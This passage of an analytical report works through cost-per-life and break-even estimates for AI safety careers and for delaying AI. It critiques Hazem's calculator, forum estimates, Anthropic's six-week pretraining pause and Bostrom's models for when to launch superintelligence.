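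The table's creator accepted the objection and added a correction based on asking what would happen if the field were half its size. Another reader thought this was nitpicking, since nobody knows the shape of the curve and returns could even increase. For example, a brilliant researcher might have no hope of solving the problem alone but a fair chance with the support of a whole organization. That is a good reason to distrust any particular curve, but if returns did increase, the average would still be wrong, because it would be too low instead of too high.

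### Hazem's calculator

Hazem's 2026 calculator uses the doubling rule with 5%, the lower end of the range suggested by the reader of the 2022 table. Hazem could not find a measurement of this number. The calculator then computes how much a student graduating in May 2029 would add to the field's total effort.

The student's career lasts only 3.6 years, because Hazem assumes AGI arrives around 2033 and either solves the remaining problems or causes a catastrophe. Junior researchers also produce less than average. Hazem bases this on a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of the faculty produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. The student counts as 0.3 of a researcher for the first two years and 0.7 after that, for a total of 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 researcher-years.

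The field's total effort is about 15,000 researcher-years on the same scale. The probability of catastrophe is the 0.75% that Hazem wrongly attributed to Samotsvety. The rest of the calculation goes like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Student's addition to total effort, 1.7 ÷ 15,000 | 0.011% |
| Share of the risk removed, at 5% per doubling | 8.4 in a million |
| Absolute reduction, from a 0.75% risk | 0.063 microdooms |
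| Part that would not happen without this student, 30% | 0.019 microdooms |
| Expected lives saved, counting 90 billion people | 1,700 |
| Expected lives saved, counting 8.3 billion people | 157 |

Most of the 90 billion are future people. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for some reason other than AI. Dividing 3.3 billion by 2% gives 165 billion future people. Hazem gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance of being permanent, which halves this to 82.5 billion. Adding the people alive today brings the total to about 90 billion. That is tiny compared with the populations other writers imagine for the long-term future, but still 11 times the number of people now living.

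At Hazem's figure of $4,000 per life for health charities, saving 1,700 lives would cost $6.8 million. Hazem reports $13.6 million, twice as much, and the stated inputs don't explain the difference. If the published total is right, the career saves about 310 people alive today instead of 157. Counting only people alive today reduces Hazem's headline figure from $5.1 million to about $470,000 in equivalent donations a year.

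Hazem's test of a more skeptical assumption is also inconsistent. Hazem says that lowering the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% cuts the $5.1 million to $1 million. But the benefit of one career is almost proportional to that percentage, so the result should be about $3 million.

The career's length matters more to a student than to someone already working. If AGI came a year earlier, the student would lose their most productive year and contribute 1.0 researcher-years instead of 1.7. With the superforecasters' timeline, which Hazem says allows work until about 2040, the student would contribute more than seven researcher-years. But the field would also do more work, so each year's work would be a smaller share of the total.

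The assumption about how unequal researchers are has a large effect too. In Hazem's reading of the Norwegian data, the median researcher produces about two thirds as much as the average researcher. In the 2023 Pareto model, the median researcher has only a ninth of the average effect, so they would be about six times as valuable under the first assumption. The Norwegian study measured research output, and the value of papers is probably more unequal than their number, so the true figure may be between the two.

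### One life a year, or one every five minutes

The LessWrong writer who put the field at about 2,000 people also estimated how many lives AI safety work saves. The low estimate was about one life per year of work, and the middle estimate was one life per five minutes of work. The writer gave up on a high estimate, which assumed that everyone would live until the heat death of the universe.

| Input | Low estimate | Middle estimate |
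|---|---|---|
| Years until extinction | 30 | 10 |
| Life-years at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Chance that the field's research works | 1% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk if it works | 1% | 5% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Life-years saved per year of work | About 40 | 1 million |

The arithmetic is right. In the middle estimate, 500 billion × 0.5 × 0.05 is 12.5 billion life-years. Dividing by 2,500 researchers and then by five years gives a million life-years per researcher per year. At 40 years per life, that is 25,000 lives, or one about every five minutes in a working year of 2,000 hours.

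The two results differ by a factor of about 24,000. The chance that the research works contributes a factor of 50, and the size of the risk reduction contributes a factor of 5. The number of researchers and the length of the research each contribute a factor of 4, because both estimates divide the field's total effect by the work that goes into it. The remaining factor of 6 comes from the life-years at stake. The assumptions about the field's success explain far more of the gap than those about population and lifespan, which take up most of the writer's calculation.

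The gap narrows if we count deaths averted instead of life-years. The low estimate assumes people have only ten years left at extinction, so saving 40 life-years averts about four deaths rather than one. The middle estimate includes 89 billion life-years for people not yet born. Excluding those life-years, and assuming each person has 50 years left at extinction, the middle estimate is about 16,600 lives saved per year of work, or one every seven minutes of work. The two estimates then differ by a factor of 4,000.

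Neither estimate includes the probability of catastrophe. Multiplying the life-years at stake by 5% is correct if the risk falls by 5 percentage points. If the risk falls by 5% of its original level, the calculation is correct only if extinction is otherwise certain. In that case, with an original risk of 10%, the seven minutes would become more than an hour, and the low estimate would fall from four lives per year of work to one every two and a half years.

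The writer also used average impact. A reader pointed out that many safety researchers may be working to make products safe to sell, and the writer replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the 2,000 do worthwhile work should adjust the number. If the field's total effect stays the same, each of those 200 reduces risk by ten times the estimate, and the other 1,800 don't reduce it at all. The average stays the same for someone who can't tell which group they will join.

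### What happens if someone else takes the job

A researcher who turns down a job doesn't necessarily leave a gap. If the employer hires someone just as good, and that person would not otherwise have worked on safety, nothing is lost. The general rule is:

> what taking the job adds = own output − replacement's output + what the replacement does elsewhere

Suppose a candidate would produce 10 units of useful research a year and the runner-up would produce 7. If the runner-up would otherwise leave the field, the candidate adds only 3 units by taking the job. Hazem's 30%, which is a judgment call, matches this case. If the runner-up would instead fill another safety job that nobody else could do and produce 5 units there, the candidate adds 8. If there is no acceptable runner-up and the post would otherwise stay empty, the candidate adds all 10.

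Hazem cites figures from MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers, as evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable. Applications have been growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. These figures could equally support the opposite conclusion. The number of applicants per working researcher is doubling about every two years, so unless most applicants are unsuitable, it should be getting easier to replace any one of them.

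Other evidence about junior researchers is mixed. According to a spring 2026 overview of hiring in the field, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships that year, about as many as the whole field employs by some counts. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* mentions 400 open roles, although more will open over the year. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so they probably reject some people who are as good as those they accept. But many also leave places empty, which suggests that the organizers see a real drop in quality below their cutoff.

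Experienced people seem much harder to replace. Organizations have trouble finding senior researchers to supervise the many juniors, and some have searched for a leader for a long time. Operations jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the requirements. A good head of operations may allow an organization to hire several more researchers, so leaving that post empty could lose more than one person's output. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and they say they leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time.

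Replaceability also depends on whether the field is short of money or of people. If employers can only afford a fixed number of researchers, each person hired keeps someone else out, but if people are scarce, a good candidate adds to the total. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* reports that funders hope to give tens of billions of dollars to AI safety in the coming years, which would make a shortage of people more likely. Hazem's 30% may then be too low for someone with experience, but could easily be too high for a new graduate competing with hundreds of similar applicants.

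Even if nobody else would have filled a researcher's job, somebody might have made the same discovery a few years later. In that case, the researcher should get credit only for the time gained. That time might be worth very little, or a great deal if the discovery would otherwise have come too late.

### From a career to a cost per life

Calculating a cost per life from these results requires a salary estimate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $300,000 to $600,000 a year for a safety employee at an AI company, so 3.6 years of work cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million.

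A donor who pays this amount for a new post should count everything that the person in it adds. With Hazem's other inputs, that is about 520 present lives, at roughly $2,100 to $4,100 each. Dividing by Hazem's 157 present lives instead would overstate the cost, at about $6,900 to $13,800 per life. The 157 leaves out the 70% that a replacement would have achieved, but an employer who hired the replacement would have paid a salary too. The cost could be lower than $2,100 to $4,100 per life, because a new graduate probably earns less than the average safety employee at an AI company. If the new post draws a researcher away from another safety job, however, the net gain is less than 520 lives and each one costs more.

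An experienced researcher would save more lives for the same salary. Someone with the field's average productivity would save about 307 present lives per year of work, at $1,000 to $2,000 per life. All of these costs depend on the 0.75% probability and would be a quarter as high with the tournament experts' 3%.

The logarithmic model from 2023 gives a much lower cost per life. With 2,000 people in the field, one more career saves about 72,000 people alive today if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Career length isn't specified in the model, but ten years at the same salaries would cost $3 million to $6 million, or $42 to $83 per life. The cost for Hazem's graduate is $2,100 to $4,100 per life. Most of the difference comes from how much doubling the field is assumed to reduce risk, which is 1.2 percentage points in the logarithmic model and less than 0.04 in Hazem's.

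## The value of postponing a catastrophe

Every estimate so far covers actions that make a catastrophe less likely. Some actions may only delay it, without changing its probability. If a company trains a dangerous model a month late but otherwise exactly as planned, the people the model would have killed still die, but a month later.

Such a delay saves almost no lives, although it changes what some people die of. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from ordinary causes at about 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year. In the invented example from the first section, a catastrophe has a 5% probability and would kill half of humanity. Delaying it by a year lowers the expected number of people it kills by about 1.55 million, but only because those people die of other causes, such as heart disease or accidents, during that year.

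What the delay gives people is time, so its value shows up in life-years:

> expected life-years gained = people alive × probability of catastrophe × fatality fraction × length of delay in years

In the example, that is 8.3 billion × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1, or 207.5 million life-years. The formula slightly overstates the total because people who die of other causes during the delay live through only part of it. For a one-year delay, the error is less than half a percent.

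Delaying a catastrophe can be valuable even if it only postpones deaths. Health charities also only postpone deaths, since a child who survives malaria dies of something else, usually decades later. The value depends on how long the postponement lasts. A catastrophe delayed by a century would kill almost nobody alive today, because nearly everyone alive today would already have died. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore value a century's delay about as highly as permanent prevention, even if humanity then dies out.

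### A billion days of life

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the value of delaying AGI by one day, assuming a population of 10 billion and a 10% chance that AGI causes extinction. Delaying that extinction by a day gives 10 billion × 0.1 × 1 day, or 1 billion expected life-days, which is about 2.7 million life-years.

The writer then priced those days using a GiveWell estimate. Kaplan (2022) estimated "very roughly" that another $300 million could save more than 30,000 lives, or less than $10,000 per life. The writer turned this into $0.50 per day of life, which implies about 55 more years of life for each person saved. A billion days at $0.50 each come to $0.5 billion.

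That is what it would cost to buy the same amount of life through health charities. Kaplan also gives an average of $5,000 per life for GiveWell's top charities, and at that price the billion days would cost only $250 million. The other inputs matter more:

| People and risk | Expected life-days from one day's delay | Value at $0.50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion, 10% risk, everyone dies | 1 billion | $500 million |
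| 8.3 billion, 10% risk, everyone dies | 830 million | $415 million |
| 8.3 billion, 10% risk, half die | 415 million | $208 million |
| 8.3 billion, 3% risk, everyone dies | 249 million | $125 million |
| 8.3 billion, 0.38% risk, everyone dies | 31.5 million | $16 million |

The estimate also assumes that delaying AGI by a day delays the deaths by a day. If AGI arrives in 2050 and might kill everyone in 2060, a day's delay moves both dates by a day. The 10% chance of extinction applies once, as one reader explained to another who thought the estimate required a 10% chance every day.

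The estimate could easily be twice the true figure for people alive today if the danger comes as late as 2060, but it is much more accurate if the danger comes within a few years.

A third reader complained that the estimate didn't discount the future. Discounting at 3% a year lowers the $500 million only to about $375 million, because it also reduces the value of saving a child, whose extra years stretch over decades. At that rate, a day gained in 2060 is worth about 37% of a day gained now, and a child's next 55 years are worth about 49% of their undiscounted total.

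The objection about practicality seems stronger to me than any of these corrections would suggest on their own.

One commenter pointed out that nobody has a project that can turn $500 million into a day's delay. The commenter suspected that some projects could buy a day for much less, but that they would have to be founded first and could not use additional money the way a malaria charity can. The low price of $0.50 reflects how cheaply charities can save lives in poor countries, not how much a day of life is worth to the person living it.

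If 10 billion people are alive today with an average of 50 years left, postponing extinction from now to a century from now would save them almost 500 billion life-years. Another commenter derived a paradox by assuming that the population and the average years remaining stay constant. Extinction in a century would then also destroy 500 billion life-years, so the delay seems to achieve nothing. But this compares the losses of two different groups of people, those alive today and those alive in a century.

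The forum writer conceded that the estimate is nearly irrelevant to people who care mainly about future generations. For them, an extra day of human history is negligible, and a delay matters only if it makes extinction less likely.

### One fortieth of prevention

The value of delaying a catastrophe, relative to preventing it, depends on how long people would live without it. Bostrom, using much the same rough method as Lewis, estimates an average of 40 more years. If a catastrophe would strike tomorrow, preventing it gives each person it would have killed 40 more years on average, and delaying it by a year gives them one, so the delay is worth about one fortieth as much.

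If 8.3 billion people have an average of 40 years left and face a 10% risk that everyone dies, permanent prevention gains 33.2 billion expected life-years. A one-year delay gains 830 million, or one fortieth as much. With Lewis's figure of 32.5 years left, the delay gains about one thirty-third as much as prevention. The probability, the population and the fatality fraction don't change this ratio, because they scale both gains by the same factor.

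A ten-year delay is worth slightly less than ten times as much as a one-year delay, because more people die of other causes before the longer delay ends. The table uses a simplified distribution, with remaining lifetimes spread evenly between zero and 80 years, which gives the right average.

| Length of delay | Average time gained per would-be victim | Share of the value of prevention |
|---|---|---|
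| 1 year | 0.99 years | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 9.4 years | 23% |
| 20 years | 17.5 years | 44% |
| 40 years | 30 years | 75% |
| 80 years | 40 years | 100% |

The ratio also depends on when the catastrophe would have happened. Under the same assumption, people still alive in 40 years will have 20 years left on average, so delaying a catastrophe at that point by a year is worth a twentieth as much as preventing it. Discounting has a similar effect. At 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth about 23 undiscounted years, so a year's delay of an immediate catastrophe is worth about one twenty-third as much as prevention.

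For AI, one fortieth may be close to the right fraction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. If the danger follows soon afterwards, nearly everyone alive today will still be alive to face it.

Permanently preventing a catastrophe gives children the most extra years of life, but delaying it by one year gives a child no more extra time than it gives a healthy adult.

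### Using the time to lower the risk

These ratios assume that the catastrophe is just as likely after the delay as before. If people use the time to make AI safer, some of the deaths never happen, and the delay becomes partly prevention. The gain then has two parts:

> expected life-years gained = people alive × fatality fraction × [(old risk − new risk) × average years left + new risk × length of delay]

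The first part counts people who would have died in the catastrophe and now live out their lives. The second counts the extra time for people who die in it anyway. Here is what a one-year delay gains with 8.3 billion people, 40 years left on average, and a 10% risk that everyone dies:

| Risk after the delay | Expected lives saved | Life-years from prevention | Life-years from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
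| 10% | 0 | 0 | 830 million | 830 million |
| 9.9% | 8.3 million | 332 million | 822 million | 1.15 billion |
| 9% | 83 million | 3.32 billion | 747 million | 4.07 billion |
| 5% | 415 million | 16.6 billion | 415 million | 17 billion |

Postponement and prevention contribute equally when a one-year pause lowers the risk by about 2.4% in relative terms, here from 10% to 9.76%. Any larger reduction makes prevention the main benefit. So unless safety research is making almost no progress, whether a pause is worthwhile depends much more on what people do with it than on its length.

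Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall. In his model of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that safety work gradually lowers the probability of disaster, and he tries many different rates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and writes that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

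Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is less hopeful. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. This is consistent with one year helping, because a one-year slowdown that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 83 million expected lives, even though the remaining risk would be far from very small.

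A delay can also increase the risk, for instance if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it. In the example, a one-year delay that raised the risk from 10% to just under 10.3% would cancel the benefit. One commenter on the Anthropic delay described below imagined an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a competitor does. If failure kills everyone and Anthropic's pause puts the competitor ahead, each person gains 0.4 expected years of life from a one-year delay but loses 8 from the higher risk.

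### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision.

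Starting one training run six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project modeled the effect and found a median delay of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

Suppose that the delay is 2.5 days, that a catastrophe would come 2.5 days later as a result, and that it has a 10% probability of killing all 8.3 billion people:

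> 8.3 billion × 0.1 × 1 × 2.5 days = 2.1 billion life-days, or 5.7 million life-years

That is six hours per person. Two days would give 4.5 million life-years, and three days would give 6.8 million. Mistakenly using the full six weeks would give 95 million, about 17 times too many.

The same 2.5 days are worth about 216,000 life-years at the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction, and 1.7 million at the AI experts' 3%. They are worth 7.1 million if Samotsvety's 25% chance of takeover is combined with Greenblatt's guess that half of humanity would die.

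All these figures assume that Anthropic's progress determines when the catastrophe happens. Amodei says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If there were a two-thirds chance that another company's AI would cause the catastrophe on the same date regardless of Anthropic's progress, the 5.7 million life-years would fall to 1.9 million.

Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The waits add up because they apply to each successive model, though research continues with slightly older models. If the catastrophe were delayed by the same amount, the 14-day wait would gain about 84 million life-years and the 60-day wait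 286 million, using the same 10% risk. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that it stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has committed to it only as a temporary experiment.

The training delay could still do far more good through safety work than by postponing a catastrophe by 2.5 days. Reducing the risk by only 17 microdooms, from 10% to about 9.998%, would save 142,000 expected lives and match the 5.7 million life-years gained from the postponement. In the logarithmic model from the previous section, two additional careers would achieve about that reduction with 2,000 people in the field.

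Nobody has published an estimate of how much the six-week pause will lower the risk. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Another wonders whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would postpone nothing, but the transferred researchers could still reduce the risk. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if safety and security have not improved enough by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

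## Deaths that continue while AI is delayed

So far, this report has treated delaying AI only as giving people more time. But advanced AI might also save lives, above all by speeding up medical research, so the calculation should include people who die waiting for it. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, which is 58 million people out of 8.3 billion. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 58 million people die whom AI would have saved. The delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe enough to save more than 58 million lives in expectation.

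### The break-even rule

Each year, 0.7% of the population dies. Lowering the risk that AI kills everyone by 0.7 percentage points saves the same number of people in expectation. A one-year delay therefore has to lower that risk by up to 0.7 points to break even, and a ten-year delay by up to about 7 points.

The bar is often lower than that. An AI that kills everyone prevents no ordinary deaths, so if there is a 10% chance of that, the year costs only 90% of 58 million lives, or 52 million. AI might also prevent only some ordinary deaths, or a year's delay to AI might hold up the cures by less than a year. A catastrophe that spares some people raises the bar, because each point of risk then costs fewer lives. Together:

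> break-even fall in risk = yearly death rate × share of deaths AI would prevent × years by which the cures are late × (1 − risk of catastrophe) ÷ fatality fraction

With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a one-year delay breaks even at these reductions:

| What AI would do | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|
| Prevent all ordinary deaths | 0.63 points |
| Prevent half of them | 0.32 points |
| Prevent a tenth of them | 0.06 points |
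| Prevent all, but the delay holds up cures by only three months | 0.16 points |
| Prevent all, but a catastrophe would kill only half of humanity | 1.26 points |
| Prevent none | 0 |

If cures always arrive ten years after the AI that discovers them, delaying AI by a year still delays the cures by a year and adds another year's worth of deaths. People who die during the ten-year wait die either way. A delay causes fewer deaths, and so needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it, only if something besides AI limits how soon cures arrive. For example, if clinical trials and new factories would hold up the cures anyway, getting the AI a year later might delay them by only a few months.

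The risk reduction needed to justify a delay can also be smaller if we count life-years. At a 10% risk, postponing a possible catastrophe by a year gives each person 0.1 years in expectation, while 0.63% of people lose whatever time AI would have given them. The gain and the loss are equal if that time is about 16 years. If it is only ten, the delay would gain life-years even if nobody used it to make AI safer.

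A short delay needs to reduce AI risk only slightly to save as many lives as it loses. The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's six-week pause in training to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which would lead to at most about 400,000 deaths. The pause breaks even if it averts 48 microdooms, or a 48-in-a-million chance of doom.

### Barnett and Kokotajlo

The 0.7% threshold comes from the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), an essay arguing that governments would handle AI badly. Matthew Barnett objected that burdensome rules could cause the early deaths of people now alive, including one's own family and friends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, asked whether Barnett would then accept a pause of one year but not ten. Barnett answered that it depended on the benefits, which would have to exceed the death rate before the COVID-19 pandemic,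 about 0.7%.

Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right threshold for people who mostly care about present humans. He guessed that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause and would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. A ten-point improvement would save 830 million lives in expectation, about 14 times the threshold.

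Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a pause would have to remove nearly all of it to have the effect Kokotajlo estimated. This is a good objection to Kokotajlo's number, but it doesn't settle whether to pause. If the risk is 10%, a one-year pause only has to remove about a sixteenth of it to offset the deaths during the delay. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could do that, but doubted the explanations people had given for how.

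Another commenter pointed out that the relevant risk is the chance of disaster if someone builds strong AGI, since a delay changes nothing if nobody does. The closest figures are the tournament participants' forecasts of extinction if AGI exists by 2070, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. If AI would prevent all ordinary deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it loses only if it removed more than two thirds of the risk superforecasters predict, or about a ninth of the risk experts predict.

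### How much a pause lowers the risk

In a later discussion with Barnett, Greenblatt argued that a well-timed pause of about five years, or even a shorter one, could easily cut the risk by a huge amount because it would massively increase the total work on safety. His estimate was roughly a factor of two. Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount.

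About 3.5% of the population dies of ordinary causes over five years. If AI would prevent all of those deaths and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a five-year pause that halves the risk of catastrophe saves lives on net when the risk starts above about 6.8%. The pause would save about 140 million expected lives on net if the risk started at 10%, but lose about 160 million if it started at 3%. If AI would prevent only half of ordinary deaths, the threshold would fall to about 3.4%.

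*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the fullest case that pausing development would do little to make AI safer. It argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it in the next version, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process. It also says current AI models have become better at doing what users want, and finds no evidence that their good behavior is an elaborate deception.

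The comparison with planes is weakest for extinction, because nobody would be left to fix the problem the way investigators can redesign the next plane after a crash. Learning from use could still prevent a catastrophe if smaller, similar failures come first. One reader of the essay also noted that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly, which is a reason to go slower.

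The essay considers a one-year delay clearly worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. It rejects a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one point, on the grounds that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At the current rate, the number would be about 580 million. The break-even rule supports both conclusions if AI would prevent all ordinary deaths, since the first delay lowers the risk by ten points per year and the second by a tenth of a point per year.

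Barnett and Greenblatt also disagreed about what trade ordinary people would accept. Greenblatt guessed that they would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, because people care more about children and younger adults living full lives than about the old living longer. Americans in their thirties have about a 0.25% chance of dying in a given year, and he halved that because people give extra weight to children. Barnett thought 1 percentage point was closer, because people spend much more on health care than on preventing extinction. He noted that a lot of that money goes to older patients, and Greenblatt partly conceded this. But spending is a poor guide to what people would accept, because hardly anyone has knowingly faced this choice.

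### What Bostrom's 97% means

Bostrom's 2026 working paper turns this trade-off into a series of models that count only existing people. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, either everyone dies at once or medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out to about 1,400 more years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

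> (1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97.1%. At a 97% risk, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years in expectation, which is slightly better than 40. The figure is therefore a break-even point for average lifespan under these assumptions. It isn't an estimate of the actual danger, and when a reader took it for a level of risk that Bostrom found acceptable, he replied that putting it that way could be highly misleading.

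Nearly all of the 97% comes from the 1,400 years. The first two rows below are Bostrom's, and the others use the same formula:

| Average years left after a successful launch | Risk below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% |
| 60 | 33.3% |
| 45 | 11.1% |
| 41 | 2.4% |
| 40 | 0% |

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, delaying it shortens no one's life, and no risk of extinction is worth taking for the sake of lifespan. AI has to add 4.4 years to the average life to justify a 10% risk of extinction, and 1.2 years to justify a 3% risk. Those gains are large by the standards of medicine, but far smaller than the gain from ending aging. Someone who expects AI to bring only ordinary medical progress can therefore accept Bostrom's method and still reject any launch that carries a substantial risk.

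Bostrom also accounts for AI making life better. If life after AI were twice as good, even 40 years of it would justify a risk of up to 50%. But people would then be taking the risk for a better life, and launching AI would not save any lives.

### How long to wait

A real choice would include waiting for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Expected lifespan is highest if the launch comes as soon as

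> risk ≤ (death rate before AI − death rate after AI) ÷ (death rate before AI + yearly rate at which the risk falls)

The model gives these waiting times:

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
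| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because little risk soon remains, and also when it is very slow, because waiting then barely reduces the risk. The best delay is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

The model overstates how many people would die during a delay, at least in the first years. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, so that people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean over 200 million deaths in the first year, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. Real death rates start low and rise as people age. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a 2.5% death rate makes it best to launch once the risk is below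 18.6%. With a death rate of 0.7%, that threshold drops to 5.6%, and a risk that starts at 20% takes about 12 years to reach it instead of 8.1 months. The best date for people alive today would be somewhat earlier, because their death rate will rise over that time, but the wait would still be years longer than in the table.

Discounting also changes the results. If a year of life is worth 3% less for each year it lies in the future, 1,400 years count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. The break-even risk in the choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 44%. In Bostrom's timing model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching if there is no safety progress, and to waiting 29 years if progress is 1% a year. Discounting matters less when progress is faster, and at 50% a year the best wait is 3.9 years with or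 without it.

Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion by giving extra years less value the more of them a person already has, since few people would flip a coin that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. He also assumes that life after AI is twice as good, and keeps the 3% discount. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in this version is 8.4 years, after which launching AI still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

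### Fast at first, then slow

The risk probably won't fall at a steady rate. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress once developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, because they can then test it, watch how it fails and use it to help with safety research. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and leaves a risk of about 10.5%.

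That pause is easy to justify by the break-even rule, because it lowers expected deaths from AI by about 790 million and adds at most 76 million ordinary deaths. Nearly all of its value comes from the assumption that the risk halves in little more than a year. That is much faster than Greenblatt's guess, and no measurement supports it.

If the best safety work can only be done once the real system exists, there is less reason to go slowly beforehand. Bostrom calls the resulting strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI is developed quickly and then held back for a time before launch. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, with the same starting risk, and that safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. In his model, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise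 would.

A company can follow the first half of this advice, hurrying towards AGI, by itself. The second half is much harder, because a pause of 1.3 years is longer than the lead any company seems to have, which Bostrom estimates at a few months. A leader that pauses for that long loses its lead unless its rivals pause too. If everyone hurries and nobody then pauses, the world misses both the early safety work and the burst of safety work that was meant to happen during the pause.

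Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push development towards less careful countries or the military, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. He also fears that a short moratorium could become permanent. A leading developer that uses its lead to pause for safety work avoids many of these problems, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. For such reasons, he writes that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

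### Who should decide, and for whom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, and also that his treatment of the living overlooks that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. Häggström expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, would be baffled by the question rather than name a figure, even one as low as 1%. Bostrom also never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to superintelligence, but doesn't demand that everyone does.

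Some of Bostrom's readers made similar complaints. He replied that he does not claim that counting only existing people is right, or that he would endorse it all things considered. It may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. Similarly, someone can analyze the risks of surgery to inform a patient's decision, even though the final choice is the patient's. Wanting one's children to live is a reason to favor a later launch, while wanting one's parents to live favors an earlier one.

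Häggström calls the limited scope a deniability clause because Bostrom can say that the conclusions depend on the assumptions. One of Bostrom's readers predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for developing AI quickly, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The objection about preferences seems stronger than the one about scope because it applies even if only people alive today count. If most of them would refuse the gamble, a longer average lifespan is a weak reason to impose it on them.

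Even a little concern for future people justifies a later launch. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula puts the launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%. People who give up that tenth can wait about 22 years, by which time the risk is 16%.

### Long lives for a few

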